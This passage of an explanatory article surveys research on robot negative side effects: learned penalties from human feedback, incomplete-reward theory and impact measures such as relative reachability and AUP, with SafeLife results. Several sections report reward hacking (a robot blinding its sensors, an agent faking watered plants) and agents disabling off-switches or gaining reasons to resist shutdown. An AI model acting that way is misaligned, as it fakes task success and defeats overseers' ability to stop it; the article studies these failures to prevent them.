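# Learning Penalties for Robot Side Effects from Human Feedback

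## What is a negative side effect?

A negative side effect is an undesired effect of an agent's actions on its environment that the agent's model leaves out. For example, a robot might have to push a box across a room to a goal as fast as it can, with a rug lying on the shortest path. The robot's designers included the box, the goal and the time each move takes in its model but overlooked the rug, so the robot completes its task but dirties the rug by pushing the box over it.

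Researchers in robotics and AI safety study how a robot like this one, which already does its job, can learn to do less damage along the way. *A Multi-Objective Approach to Mitigate Negative Side Effects* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2020) proposed that the robot should learn a penalty function from people's feedback or its own exploration. This function is a second score, separate from the task's reward, that penalizes each harmful action. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022) gave a fuller account with formal definitions, and is the source of the box and rug example.

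### The shortest path to the goal

Suppose the room is a grid. The shortest route takes 10 steps and crosses two rug cells, a detour around the rug takes 14 steps, and the owner rates the harm as 5 for each rug cell the box crosses. The route lengths are invented, but 5 is the penalty for mild damage in the box-pushing experiments of Saisubramanian and colleagues, where every action takes one unit of time.

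The usual way to write down such a problem is a Markov decision process, or MDP, a model of step-by-step choice. Its parts are these:

- A state *s* describes the situation at one moment. In the box-pushing experiments it holds the robot's position, whether the robot is pushing the box, and the type of surface in the current cell.
- An action *a* is something the robot can do in a state, such as move one cell north.
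- The transition function T(s, a, s′) gives the probability that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s′*. A robot with slippery wheels would have several possible next states. The robot in this example always ends up where it steers.
- The reward function R(s, a) attaches a number to each action in each state. Here every step earns −1 until the box reaches the goal, so a faster delivery earns more.

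"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, and not on how the robot got there.

A policy π is a rule that assigns an action to every state. Its value is the total reward that the robot can expect from following it:

V^π(s) = R(s, π(s)) + γ Σ T(s, π(s), s′) V^π(s′)

The sum runs over all possible next states, and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards that arrive later. With γ set to 1 for simplicity, the short route has a value of −10 and the detour −14. The optimal policy is the one with the highest value, so a robot following it takes the short route and dirties the rug. With γ = 0.95, as in the 2022 experiments, the values are about −8.0 and −10.2, so the short route is still optimal.

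A better planner would therefore make no difference, since it would find the same 10 steps. Nor would a better camera. The surface type is already part of the state, and the robot can register that it is on a rug. The reward function simply has no term that depends on it. By the owner's reckoning the short route does 10 units of harm and the detour none, but neither number enters the calculation. (How many extra steps the owner should accept to save the rug, a quantity called slack, is a separate decision.)

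The same thing can happen without a reward function. *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models*, a 2022 position paper, describes the risk in automated planning when the planner receives an underspecified goal.

### Probability, penalty and tolerance

A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions that a robot passes through, written ζ = {(s₁, a₁), …, (sₙ, aₙ)}. E is the environment, here the room and everything in it. Saisubramanian and colleagues define a negative side effect as an event that occurs with probability N(ζ, E) when the robot follows ζ in E. In the room with the rug, N is 1 for the 10-step route and 0 for the detour. If someone rolls up the rug, N is 0 for both routes, although the robot moves exactly as before. A designer therefore cannot work out N from knowledge of the robot alone.

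A second function, R_N,θ(ζ, E), gives the penalty, where θ is the user's tolerance. One owner might assign the short route a penalty of 10, while another, who plans to throw the rug out next week, might assign it 0. After this definition, the notation omits θ, and the learning method uses a single function, R_N.

A side effect is negative if people mind it, regardless of how much the robot changes its surroundings. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) points out that a robot doesn't need to avoid a side effect that everyone likes.

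A side effect is Markovian when it results immediately from a single action in a single state, so the trajectory in the definition reduces to one pair (s, a). Dirtying the rug is Markovian because each push over a rug cell marks it immediately. The penalty for the whole route is then the sum of the penalties for its steps, which is 10 for eight steps at 0 and two at 5.

Some harms do not break up this way. In *Planning and Learning for Non-markovian Negative Side Effects Using Finite State Controllers*, Srivastava, Saisubramanian and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that speeds through puddles, which a user may tolerate now and then but not as a habit. In one version of their example, a mild side effect occurs only if the car drives fast through puddles, with no pedestrians nearby, for more than 25% of its trajectory. No single puddle triggers the effect, and the car's state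 doesn't record how often it has sped through puddles. Adding that record would make the effect Markovian, but extra features enlarge the state space and can make the driving problem require too much computation to solve. Whether a harm is Markovian thus depends partly on how the designers chose to describe the world. *Adaptive querying for reward learning from human feedback*, a 2026 study with a physical robot arm, limits its definition of negative side effects to "immediate" ones, which excludes the puddle habit.

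A side effect is avoidable if some policy completes the task with N(ζ, E) = 0 on every trajectory that the policy can produce. The 14-step detour makes the dirty rug avoidable. If the rug covered the whole floor, it would be unavoidable. The definition doesn't limit how long the task may take, so a 100-step detour would count just as well, though Saisubramanian and colleagues suggest that an owner might prefer some dirt to a robot that takes ten times as long. If every way around the rug carried even a tiny chance of the robot slipping onto it with the box, the side effect would count as unavoidable.

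Severity could take any value, but the experiments mostly use two levels. In the 2022 box-pushing and driving tests, the penalty is 5 for a mild side effect and 10 for a severe one. Driving fast through a puddle is mild, but doing it next to a pedestrian is severe. *Adaptive querying for reward learning from human feedback* uses the same penalties for a robot arm that carries a block across a cluttered table to a bin, where hitting a cardboard box is mild and hitting a glass bowl is severe. The researchers chose these numbers for their experiments, but a robot that adds up penalties will still treat hitting two cardboard boxes as exactly as bad as hitting one glass bowl.

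### Seven properties of side effects

*Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, a survey of the field by Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, classifies side effects by seven properties, including severity and avoidability. Some of the household examples below come from the survey, and the rest are added as illustrations.

| Property | Possible values | Household example |
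|---|---|---|
| Severity | Mild to safety-critical | A dirty rug is mild; a robot vacuum that locks onto a sleeping person's hair is far worse |
| Reversibility | Reversible or irreversible | Someone can repaint a marked wall, but a broken vase stays broken |
| Avoidability | Avoidable or unavoidable | A clean detour exists, or the rug covers the whole floor |
| Frequency | Common or rare | Dirty rugs are rare across all homes and common in a home full of rugs |
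| Stochasticity | Deterministic or probabilistic | A box always dirties the rug; a robot that slips scratches the wall only some of the time |
| Observability | Full, partial or none | A camera picks up a scratch on the wall but not a dent in the floor under the box |
| Exclusivity | Prevents the task or does not | A toppled plant pot blocks the doorway the box must pass through; a dirty rug blocks nothing |

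A robot may observe a scratch it has just made but have no information that anyone objects to it. Recognising a change as unwanted requires much broader knowledge of the world than detecting it does. When a person gives feedback, that person supplies the judgement, so the robot may only need to sense the conditions that trigger the harm, such as the rug under the box.

Exclusivity, meaning whether a side effect prevents the system from completing its task, affects how easily designers notice the problem. In Boston, self-driving cars programmed not to hit obstacles stopped in front of seagulls that refused to move, and the failure was obvious because the cars could not continue. Designers tend to overlook side effects that don't interfere with the task, partly because there is no such obvious failure. A public repository that accompanies the survey, hosted by Oregon State University, lists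 reported cases with the setting, place and date of each incident. It is partly meant to give researchers test cases beyond the small grid simulations that much of this work relies on.

### Reward hacking and accidents

Side effects are easy to confuse with reward hacking, in which an agent exploits a flaw in its reward to score well without doing what the designer wanted. Amodei and colleagues trace both to the designer choosing the wrong objective. Their fictional cleaning robot causes a side effect when it knocks over a vase because that lets it clean faster. It hacks its reward when it is rewarded for an environment free of messes and disables its vision so that it won't find any.

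Simple grid simulations reproduce both reward hacking and negative side effects. In *Parenting* (2019), an agent has to water dry plants and is rewarded for each green cell. It hacks this reward by stepping into a bucket of water, which makes the entire garden appear watered. In another simulation from the paper, a box is in the way of the agent's goal, and the agent can get there fastest by pushing the box into a corner, where it can't be retrieved. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) has a similar puzzle, modelled on the game Sokoban, with a reward that depends only on reaching the goal.

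A rough test is whether the task got done. The agent with the box reached its goal, but the garden is still dry. The distinction affects the remedy because a learned penalty leaves the original reward in place, and Saisubramanian and colleagues explicitly assume that this reward is sound for the task. If the box-pushing robot earned its reward by covering the sensor that checks for the box, a penalty for dirty rugs would not get the box delivered, because a penalty that ranks below the task's reward cannot correct that reward. Human feedback itself can help with either fault. In *Parenting*, a person who compares clips of the agent's behaviour would never prefer the one with the bucket.

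"Accident" causes a different confusion. Amodei and colleagues use it for all unintended harm from poorly designed AI systems, including side effects, but in everyday use an accident is a failure of execution. If a robot drops a box because its gripper fails, it had an acceptable plan and carried it out badly, and changing its reward would not fix the gripper.

Side effects can be hard to separate from other kinds of failure. The survey by Saisubramanian and colleagues excludes system failures and deliberate attacks, yet its example of a probabilistic side effect is a robot that slips while pushing a box and scratches the wall in 20 percent of its slips. That looks a lot like poor control. One way to reconcile the two is to ask whether a different policy on the same hardware would reduce the harm. If the robot could keep further from the wall, the choice of route is at fault, and a penalty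 could change it. The vacuum that caught a sleeping woman's hair in South Korea is harder to classify. The survey lists it as a side effect, but the machine had mistaken the hair for dust, which is at least as much an error of perception.

### Undesirable but not catastrophic

Most of this research deals with harms that people would like to reduce but can tolerate. Saisubramanian and colleagues study only side effects that are not safety-critical, that always occur when the robot takes certain actions in certain states, and that do not stop it from completing its task. Their method for learning from feedback also requires the harm to be Markovian. The dirty rug meets all these conditions.

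The definition is restricted to tolerable harm because their formulation puts completing the task ahead of avoiding side effects. That priority is reasonable when the harm is to a rug, but indefensible when a person's life is at risk. The survey describes a different response to safety-critical failures, in which engineers redesign the model and test it extensively before redeployment. Its example is a self-driving car that fails to detect a construction worker's hand gestures.

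Other methods share much of this scope. Of the ten approaches that the survey tabulates, eight address deterministic side effects and two do not distinguish between deterministic and nondeterministic ones, so none specifically targets harms that occur only some of the time. The survey also conjectures that many real side effects, such as a car soaking pedestrians, are serious enough to need attention but not to justify suspending the service. This is plausible, but the survey does not present it as a measured result.

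## Why can designers not list side effects in advance?

Designers can anticipate some side effects and, as Saisubramanian and colleagues accept in their survey, deal with those before release. If someone had mentioned the rug during development, the robot would probably go around it. But nobody can list every side effect, for several separate reasons, and a planner places no value on avoiding the ones left out.

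### A missing term counts as zero

The box-pushing robot saves four steps by crossing the rug, but it would also cross the rug to save one step, or a hundredth of a step. Amodei and colleagues put the point generally: an agent whose objective covers one aspect of a large environment may cause major disruption elsewhere for even a tiny advantage in its task. In a sum of rewards, a missing term has the same effect as a term of zero. A standard planner therefore can't distinguish a feature that nobody cares about from one that the designer forgot. (A method called inverse reward design tries to get around this by treating the written reward as partial evidence of what the designer wanted.)

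Indifference alone doesn't explain why the results tend to be bad, since a robot that ignores the rug could in principle leave it cleaner. Amodei and colleagues argue that the environment may already reflect people's preferences, so disrupting it is more likely to do harm than good. This is a claim about averages, and it seems right for a living room but less obviously right for a derelict garage.

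If the designer adds a penalty for the rug, other side effects still go unpenalized. Suppose a third route takes 12 steps and knocks over a vase. With a penalty of 5 for each rug cell, the short route now scores −20, the vase route −12 and the clean detour −14. The robot therefore takes the vase route and breaks the vase instead of dirtying the rug.

*Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping* (Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2021) reports a similar result in simulation, using a robot in a 15-by-15 grid that contained a rug and a vase. In one condition, the robot received disapproval for the harmful actions on its route, disabled only those actions and planned again. It did about as much damage as a robot with no feedback, because the replacement actions could be just as harmful or worse. An itemised list of prohibitions has the same weakness, since it may omit harmful actions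 that the robot could take instead. The robot did better when it used the feedback to predict which other actions would cause harm.

### Preconditions and consequences

Two old problems in knowledge representation, a field of AI, suggest that designers could not complete the list even with more effort. The qualification problem is that nobody can state every condition that must hold for an action to have its expected effect. Pushing a box north moves it north unless it is jammed against a raised floorboard, a child is sitting on it, or the wheels are wet. The ramification problem is that nobody can state every indirect consequence of an action. Pushing the box may also spill the cup on top of it, drag grit across the floor, or leave the box blocking a heater. Saisubramanian and colleagues cite both problems as practical obstacles to writing a complete model.

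The rug example involves both, because dirt on the rug is an indirect consequence of the push and occurs only if the box has a dirty underside and nobody has covered the rug with a sheet. Amodei and colleagues also see a link to the frame problem, the difficulty of efficiently describing everything an action leaves unchanged.

Neither problem arises in a small simulation, because the designer programs the world as well as the robot. In the grid with the rug and the vase, the complete list of harms has two entries. Simulated testing before release can therefore reveal only the effects that the simulator's builders thought to include.

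To keep planning manageable, designers also leave out details they know about. Each yes-or-no feature doubles the number of possible states, so twenty of them multiply it by over a million. A designer might leave out whether the rug is clean, because that doesn't affect how fast a box reaches its goal.

Even if designers can't write a complete list of side effects, a partial one could still be useful. Amodei and colleagues point out that side effects can be similar across very different tasks. For example, a painting robot and a cleaning robot should both avoid knocking over furniture. A few dozen general entries might prevent much of the ordinary damage, but they would help less with side effects peculiar to one household.

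### Homes the designer never saw

Saisubramanian and colleagues give two examples of how a design that seems harmless in testing can cause trouble once it reaches many homes. A robot vacuum in Florida ran over animal faeces and kept cleaning, smearing the mess around the house. The risk of a vacuum catching someone's hair became known only after the product went on sale in Asia. The researchers also note that a software upgrade can introduce new side effects.

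More testing would catch some side effects, but a small sample will probably miss rare conditions. Suppose that one home in 10,000 has a feature that a robot will damage. A company that tests in 100 randomly chosen homes has about a 1 percent chance of finding such a home. If the company sells a million robots, about 100 households will have the problem.

Designers can still add an entry to the list after a failure. When self-driving cars in Boston stopped for seagulls, engineers programmed them to edge forward to startle the birds and then drive on. This fix was practical because the failure was easy to notice and the solution suited every car in the fleet. A dirty rug in one living room is harder to notice, and a solution for it would not suit every home.

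### What does an incomplete reward cost?

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) built a mathematical model to find out when leaving things out of a reward matters.

In their model, a person cares about L attributes of the world, each measured so that more is better. The person's utility U(s) is continuous and rises with every attribute. The robot receives a proxy utility that depends on only J of the attributes, where J < L. A constraint C(s) ≤ 0 represents shared resources. C also rises with every attribute, so when C(s) = 0, the robot can increase one attribute only by reducing another. Each attribute has a minimum value, b. The robot keeps changing the world until the proxy approaches its highest possible value.

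Their example is a content recommendation system. The designer cares equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but rewards the system only for the first two. The squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100. The table applies these rules to an invented starting point, and no attribute can fall below zero.

| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | True utility |
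|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

The proxy rises throughout, while true utility rises at first and then falls below its starting level. A designer who checked only the early results would think the system was working.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute left out of the reward ends at its lowest possible value. If one were higher, the robot could lower it, use the freed resources to increase a rewarded attribute, and score better.

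The main theorem gives the condition under which optimizing an incomplete proxy can make a person's utility arbitrarily low. The condition is that, for every utility level u, the set of states that are both feasible and worth at least u is compact. Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. The theorem covers continuous proxies that rise with each attribute they include but omit at least one. The condition holds if and only if, for every such proxy, every omitted attribute and every u, full optimization eventually brings the person's utility down to u or lower when that attribute's floor is low enough. Choosing a cleverer subset of attributes to reward or a different optimization algorithm doesn't help.

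The result fails if the attributes can substitute for each other without limit. For example, if the person's utility is the sum of two attributes and that sum may not exceed 10, the robot can raise one to a million and lower the other to 10 minus a million, and utility is still 10. The result also fails if every omitted attribute has a minimum high enough to limit the damage, as the zeros in the table do.

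The person can also prevent the loss by regularly replacing the proxy with one built on the attributes they currently care about most. This can guarantee an improvement, but only if the robot does not waste resources and changes the world slowly relative to the person's reactions. If the robot may waste resources, the best worst-case strategy is to switch it off immediately.

The theorem fits the box-pushing robot only loosely. Once the robot is on the 10-step route, dirtying more of the rug would not speed up the delivery, so it has no reason to ruin the whole rug, and the loss stays at 10. As in the theorem, though, the robot sacrifices an omitted feature whenever doing so helps it make progress on the task.

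The model also assumes that the reward is incomplete. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* borrows its explanation from economics, where contracts routinely fail to cover every eventuality because the parties make mistakes, can't enforce some terms, or would need too much time, effort or money to think through and draft them all. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) develops this comparison and urges researchers to treat misspecified rewards as a fundamental problem, not just a result of poor engineering. It argues that human agents fill the gaps by considering which actions their community regards as wrong. For example, a removal worker whose contract doesn't mention rugs will usually still lift a box over one.

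### The same damage, different penalties

Even a complete list of side effects would not tell the robot how much each one matters. Saisubramanian, Roberts and Zilberstein asked users about this in *Understanding User Attitudes Towards Negative Side Effects of AI Systems* (2021). According to Saisubramanian's conference talk, *Challenges and Directions in Avoiding Negative Side Effects* (2021), they recruited 500 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to answer a preliminary questionnaire. They invited 300 of them to complete two surveys and obtained 183 valid responses to each. One survey described a robot vacuum that sprays water on the wall as it cleans, and the other described a self-driving car that gives its passengers a bumpy ride over potholes and brakes harshly at stop signs.

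Participants answered questions on four matters:

- whether they would tolerate side effects that are not safety-critical
- how such side effects would affect their trust in the system
- whether they would help the system reduce the harm, by giving feedback, marking out safe regions or rearranging the environment
- whether they would accept somewhat worse performance, such as a longer route, to avoid the harm

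Respondents were generally willing to help and to accept a longer route, though they accepted a longer route more readily for the car than for the vacuum. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein give percentages for what appears to be the same survey. The recruitment figures and scenarios match, but they report 180 valid responses for each system.

| Response | Household robot | Self-driving car |
|---|---|---|
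| Would tolerate the side effect | 76.66% | 87.77% for bumps, 57.22% for hard braking |
| Trust unaffected | 52.22% | 50.55% |
| Trust may suffer if the problem continues | 34.44% | 42.78% |
| Would make a modification to reduce the harm | 74.45% (a protective sheet) | 92.5% (a pothole sensor) |

Of those willing to install the sheet, 64.39% would pay $10 for it, and 62.04% would pay $50 for the sensor.

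The participants were judging imagined machines, and they might feel differently after living with wet walls for a month. The researchers also named each side effect for them, so the answers measure tolerance and are little evidence of whether anyone could have foreseen the harm. But even a designer who anticipated the wet wall would have no single correct penalty for it, because roughly three in four people would tolerate it and the rest would not.

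What people want can also depend on the moment. *Robot Behavior Personalization from Sparse User Feedback* (2024) includes sample statements from users about household tasks. In one, the user wants the robot to water the plants on weekdays but only give a reminder on weekends. In another, the user accepts help with folding laundry, but not while they are at the closet, where space is tight. In *Towards Natural Language Environment* (2026), a participant worried that a robot with too much autonomy would move things they were still using. A designer cannot know in advance whether a half-full mug is clutter or coffee that someone is still drinking.

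A robot's user is better placed than its designer to identify side effects. Saisubramanian and colleagues note that a user can generally estimate the probability of a side effect by watching what the robot does in its actual surroundings.

### A rule to touch nothing else

A designer might object that no list is necessary, because the robot could follow a rule to deliver the box and change nothing else.

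This rule does not protect the rug when applied to the robot's own model. The state records the type of surface but not its condition, so dirtying the rug does not change the state, and the 10-step route complies with the rule. If the designer extends the rule to every physical change, the robot can't move, because its wheels disturb dust and its motor drains the battery. The designer must then decide which changes count, which requires the list the rule was meant to replace.

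Suppose the designer does list the rug and forbids the robot to dirty or move it. If the rug covers the whole floor, the robot has no permitted route and leaves the box where it is, even if the owner would gladly have accepted some dirt. If the rug is rolled up across the doorway, the owner would probably want the robot to nudge it aside, but the rule forbids that too.

An exception for changes that the task requires would fix both cases, but it would not limit how much effort the robot spends avoiding other changes. The robot would take a 100-step detour to save a corner of a rug that its owner plans to throw out. Impact measures soften the rule by penalizing changes instead of forbidding them.

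Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that, in their model, any gain in the proxy also increases the person's utility if the robot holds every omitted attribute constant and the proxy matches the person's utility for the remaining attributes. But they consider it difficult to make a robot hold a large and unknown set of attributes constant.

Zhang, Durfee and Singh developed a more practical version in 2018, which the survey by Saisubramanian and colleagues describes. Their agent starts by treating every feature it is unsure about as locked. If it can complete the task without changing any of them, it does so. Otherwise, it asks a person which ones it may change.

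## Would a general penalty for changing the environment be enough?

An impact measure reduces the robot's reward according to how far its surroundings have moved from a reference state, and nobody has to tell the robot about rugs. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the reward for one step as:

r(s, a) − β · d(s′, b)

Here r is the task reward, s′ is the state after the action, b is a baseline state that stands for "no change", and d measures how far s′ deviates from b. The weight β, which some papers call λ, sets how much task reward the robot will give up to avoid a given amount of change.

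With a suitable β, the robot walks around a vase in its path because breaking it would save only a little time. It still breaks eggs to make an omelette because the omelette earns a large reward.

### Choosing a baseline

The simplest baseline is the starting state of the world. This works in a room where nothing moves except the robot. Krakovna and colleagues also tried it in a simulated restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries sushi towards a customer while the robot crosses the room to its goal. Once the customer eats the sushi, nobody can restore the starting state, so with two of the three deviation measures tested, the robot took the sushi off the belt. Researchers call it interference when a robot blocks a change that someone else is making.

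The inaction baseline is the state the world would be in if the robot had done nothing since the start. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the robot is not penalized for letting it pass. Now suppose the belt carries a vase that will fall off the end and break, and the robot earns 50 points for lifting it off. In the baseline, the vase ends up broken. After collecting its reward, the robot is therefore penalized at every step for the vase being whole, and it can end the penalty by putting the vase back on the belt. Undoing the benefit of its own task in this way is called offsetting. A measure that penalizes only irreversible losses can avoid this problem, because the robot can always put the vase back and so is not penalized for lifting it.

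*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the stepwise inaction baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing for that one step. The robot is penalized only once for lifting the vase, when it earns the reward, so it has no reason to put it back.

The stepwise baseline can miss delayed harm. If a robot drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still intact a moment later, and by the time it lands, it would break even if the robot did nothing. The usual remedy is a rollout, in which the robot simulates doing nothing from both the state after its action and the baseline state, then compares the two futures. This requires a model that can predict those futures.

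Even with rollouts, the stepwise baseline removes some incentives that people would want to keep. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot that opens the front door to go to a shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The robot is penalized for the broken vase as soon as it opens the door. On the next step, the baseline already includes the vase breaking, so closing the door doesn't reduce the robot's penalty. With the ordinary inaction baseline, in which the door never opened, the robot would have a reason to close it.

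### Measuring the deviation

One way to measure deviation is by how hard it would be to get back to the baseline state. But this gives the maximum penalty to any irreversible action, whether the robot breaks one vase or a hundred. In the Sokoban-like puzzle from *AI Safety Gridworlds*, the robot can't restore the starting state whichever way it pushes the box, so the penalty gives it no reason to keep the box out of the corner.

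Relative reachability, the measure that Krakovna and colleagues proposed in 2018, counts how many options the robot has lost:

d(s′, b) = (1/|S|) Σ max(reach(b, x) − reach(s′, x), 0)

The sum runs over every state x, and |S| is the number of states. In the simplest version, reach(b, x) is 1 if the robot can eventually get from b to x and 0 if it can't. A discounted version gives less credit for states that take longer to reach.

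In the room with the rug, suppose the robot's model records whether each of the two rug cells on the short route is clean, and everything else can take 50 configurations, which the robot can move between freely. Dirtying the first cell makes 100 of the 200 possible states permanently unreachable, for a penalty of 0.5. Dirtying the second removes another 50, for a penalty of 0.25. The short route therefore scores −10 − 0.75β and the detour scores −14, so the robot takes the detour if β is above about 5.3.

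The penalty for the second stain is half the penalty for the first, although the owner minds both equally, because the measure counts states rather than harm. The original box-pushing robot, whose state representation doesn't include dirt, would receive no penalty on either route.

Attainable utility preservation, or AUP, measures lost and gained abilities instead of lost states. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli give the robot a set of auxiliary reward functions R₁, …, R_N, which need not have anything to do with its task. Q_i(s, a) is the total discounted reward the robot could collect under R_i if it took action a now and then pursued R_i as well as possible. With ∅ for doing nothing, the formulas are:

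PENALTY(s, a) = Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − β · PENALTY(s, a) / SCALE(s)

SCALE(s) is usually the sum of the Q_i(s, ∅), which makes the penalty a proportion of what the robot could achieve by default.

The auxiliary rewards can be random. Breaking a vase interferes with every goal that involves the vase, so a random set of goals is likely to include some that the breakage affects. In a small simulation with a crate, five random reward functions were enough to prevent the side effect.

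AUP also penalizes gains in ability. Suppose a robot is about to be switched off and can disable the switch. Staying on would increase its ability to pursue almost any goal, so a penalty on losses alone wouldn't discourage it from disabling the switch. However, Krakovna and colleagues point out that penalizing gains can hold a robot back from desirable changes more than penalizing only losses would.

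Turner and colleagues compared these choices in five grid simulations. The full version of AUP, with stepwise inaction and rollouts, got the best outcome in all five. Relative reachability with the ordinary inaction baseline failed two. The robot disabled its off-switch in one and put the rescued vase back on the belt in the other. The researchers expected relative reachability to pass all five if it used AUP's baseline and also penalized gains.

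### Rewarding future tasks

Krakovna and colleagues derived their 2020 measure from a reason for caring about side effects at all, which is that people may want the robot to do something else later in the same place. A robot that breaks a vase today can't put flowers in it tomorrow. The robot therefore earns a bonus for the tasks that remain possible:

bonus(s) = β · D(s) · Σ F(i) · E[γ^N_i(s)]

F(i) is the probability of future task i, and N_i(s) is the number of steps the robot would need to complete it from state s. E is the expected value, since the number of steps may vary. D(s) is 1 when the current task ends and 1 − γ before then. In the experiments, each future task was to reach a particular state, and each state was equally likely to be the goal.

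On its own, this bonus encourages the robot to interfere. If someone is eating lunch, future tasks that involve the food will soon be impossible, so the robot has a reason to take the food away. Replacing N_i(s) with the larger of N_i(s) and N_i(b), where b is the inaction baseline, removes this incentive. With γ = 0.95, a goal 3 steps away is normally worth about 0.86, but it is worth only about 0.60 if it would have been 10 steps away had the robot done nothing. A goal that would have been impossible under the baseline is worth nothing, so the robot gains nothing by saving the food.

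The paper proves that this removes interference incentives in deterministic environments, where the measure also gives the robot the same incentives as relative reachability. The proof doesn't extend to random environments. If a visitor knocks over a vase 10 percent of the time, the robot should leave the visitor alone on those occasions and avoid breaking the vase on the others. That requires comparing its behaviour with what would otherwise have happened on each occasion, and the researchers did not know how to do this outside a simulation.

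Calculating the bonus exactly eliminated side effects and interference in four grid simulations, but the calculation ran out of memory on a fifth, a puzzle with three boxes and three coins. On that puzzle, an agent that used a neural network to approximate the bonus averaged 1.04 side effects per episode, compared with 3 for an agent without the bonus.

Planners can use the same idea when they have a better estimate of what the robot will have to do next. In *Anticipatory Planning* (2023), a robot moves coloured blocks between regions. A planner that considers only the current task puts an unwanted block in the blue region, where it obstructs the second task. A planner that estimates how much work future tasks will take puts the block in the white region, which takes slightly more work at the start. This approach protects an owner's belongings only if they matter to the robot's later tasks.

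### The SafeLife experiments

Most of these tests used tiny worlds. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a harder one and concluded that relative reachability and AUP needed more research before anyone could apply them to large, changing environments. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) then tested AUP in SafeLife.

SafeLife is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on how many living neighbours they have. An agent moves through the grid and can create or destroy cells. SafeLife's environments have billions of possible states, and a small disturbance can spread. The agent earns reward for maintaining grey cells in marked areas in the "append" tasks and for removing red cells in the "prune" task. The grid also contains green cells, which don't affect the reward. The side-effect score measures how far the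 final arrangement of green cells differs from the one that would have developed naturally. Disturbing one green pattern adds about 4 points.

The researchers compared five agents:

- PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm trained only on the task reward
- DQN, another standard algorithm trained only on the task reward
- AUP, trained with PPO on the task reward minus the AUP penalty
- AUP-proj, which used a cruder auxiliary reward, a random projection of a simplified image of the grid
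- Naive, which lost reward for every cell that differed from its starting condition

The AUP agent had a single auxiliary reward, which nobody designed. The agent explored at random for 100,000 steps, and a neural network learned to compress its observations into one number, which became the reward. The agent spent the next million steps learning to predict how much of this reward it could earn. It then trained on the actual task, in most cases for 3.9 million steps, while β rose from 0.001 to 0.1.

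| Task | AUP's side effects compared with PPO's | AUP's reward compared with PPO's |
|---|---|---|
| Append, few green cells | 27.8% | Higher |
| Append, more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Append, with new cells appearing at random | 39% | 111% |
| Prune | About 75% | About the same |

Naive caused fewer side effects than AUP in the prune task and in the append task with more green cells, though it earned less reward in both. Little in those environments changes unless the agent changes it, so the starting state is a good baseline. When new cells appeared at random, Naive usually earned no reward, and DQN also did very poorly. The paper contradicts itself about AUP-proj on this task, reporting both that it did extremely poorly and that it matched AUP's reward with 48% fewer side effects than PPO.

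The paper's data suggest that the results depend on which environments are randomly generated, so the exact percentages deserve some caution. In a separate set of runs on the easiest append task, which used different environments, AUP with the same settings had just over half of PPO's side effects, rather than 27.8%, and 98% of its reward. The main comparison also tested agents in the environments where they had trained, but AUP still caused fewer side effects than PPO when every episode took place in a new environment.

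It is also unclear why the method works as well as it does. Using four or eight auxiliary rewards gave surprisingly poor results, although adding more had helped in the small grids. Raising β to 0.5 made the agent more cautious, and at higher values it stopped moving. Still, Turner and colleagues reduced damage to the green cells without specifying that those cells mattered, which is what impact measures are mainly meant to do.

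### When doing nothing is not safe

Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, criticize the baseline, the deviation measure and the weight. Most baselines assume that inaction is harmless. That is reasonable for a cleaning robot but not for a car on a motorway, which will crash if its controller does nothing. Krakovna and colleagues had noticed that on a winding road, where the default is always a crash, such a baseline would not penalize a car for spilling coffee on its seats. Following the road would be a better baseline, but someone would have to define it, and a different baseline for each other kind of task.

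Rollouts raise a similar problem. If the robot calculates an action's effect by imagining that it does nothing afterward, it can consider jumping but can't plan the landing. Lindner and colleagues suggest simulating what the robot would do next under its current policy instead.

In chaotic environments, almost every action looks significant. A robot that moves across a room may slightly alter next month's weather. If it could predict this, it would stay still unless β were very small, and then the penalty might no longer prevent real damage. A coarser description of the world helps somewhat, but the altered weather would eventually show up there too. Lindner and colleagues propose comparing the probabilities of different outcomes with and without the robot's actions, which averages out disturbances from other sources, but they knew of no working version.

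Lindner and colleagues also regard offsetting as unsolved, because existing baselines either permit all of it or prevent all of it. A robot should close the door it opened, but it should not put the rescued vase back on the belt. In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues had already suggested rewarding the robot in every state where the task is complete. A robot that earns reward for as long as the vase is whole has no reason to break it. Lindner and colleagues reply that a reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also outweigh the penalty for other side effects, that some tasks have no final state, and that a robot which keeps earning reward has a reason to resist being switched off.

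Choosing the penalty's weight, β, is still difficult. Turner and colleagues suggested starting with a high β and lowering it until the robot does something useful. But the useful range may be very narrow, and Lindner and colleagues point out that a designer who lowers β in fixed steps could go straight from a robot that does nothing to one that does damage.

### Adjusting the weight during use

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, address the choice of weight by changing it as the system operates. They also replace AUP's Q-functions, which are expensive to learn, with any functions q_i that give each action a numerical score. The agent chooses the action that maximizes

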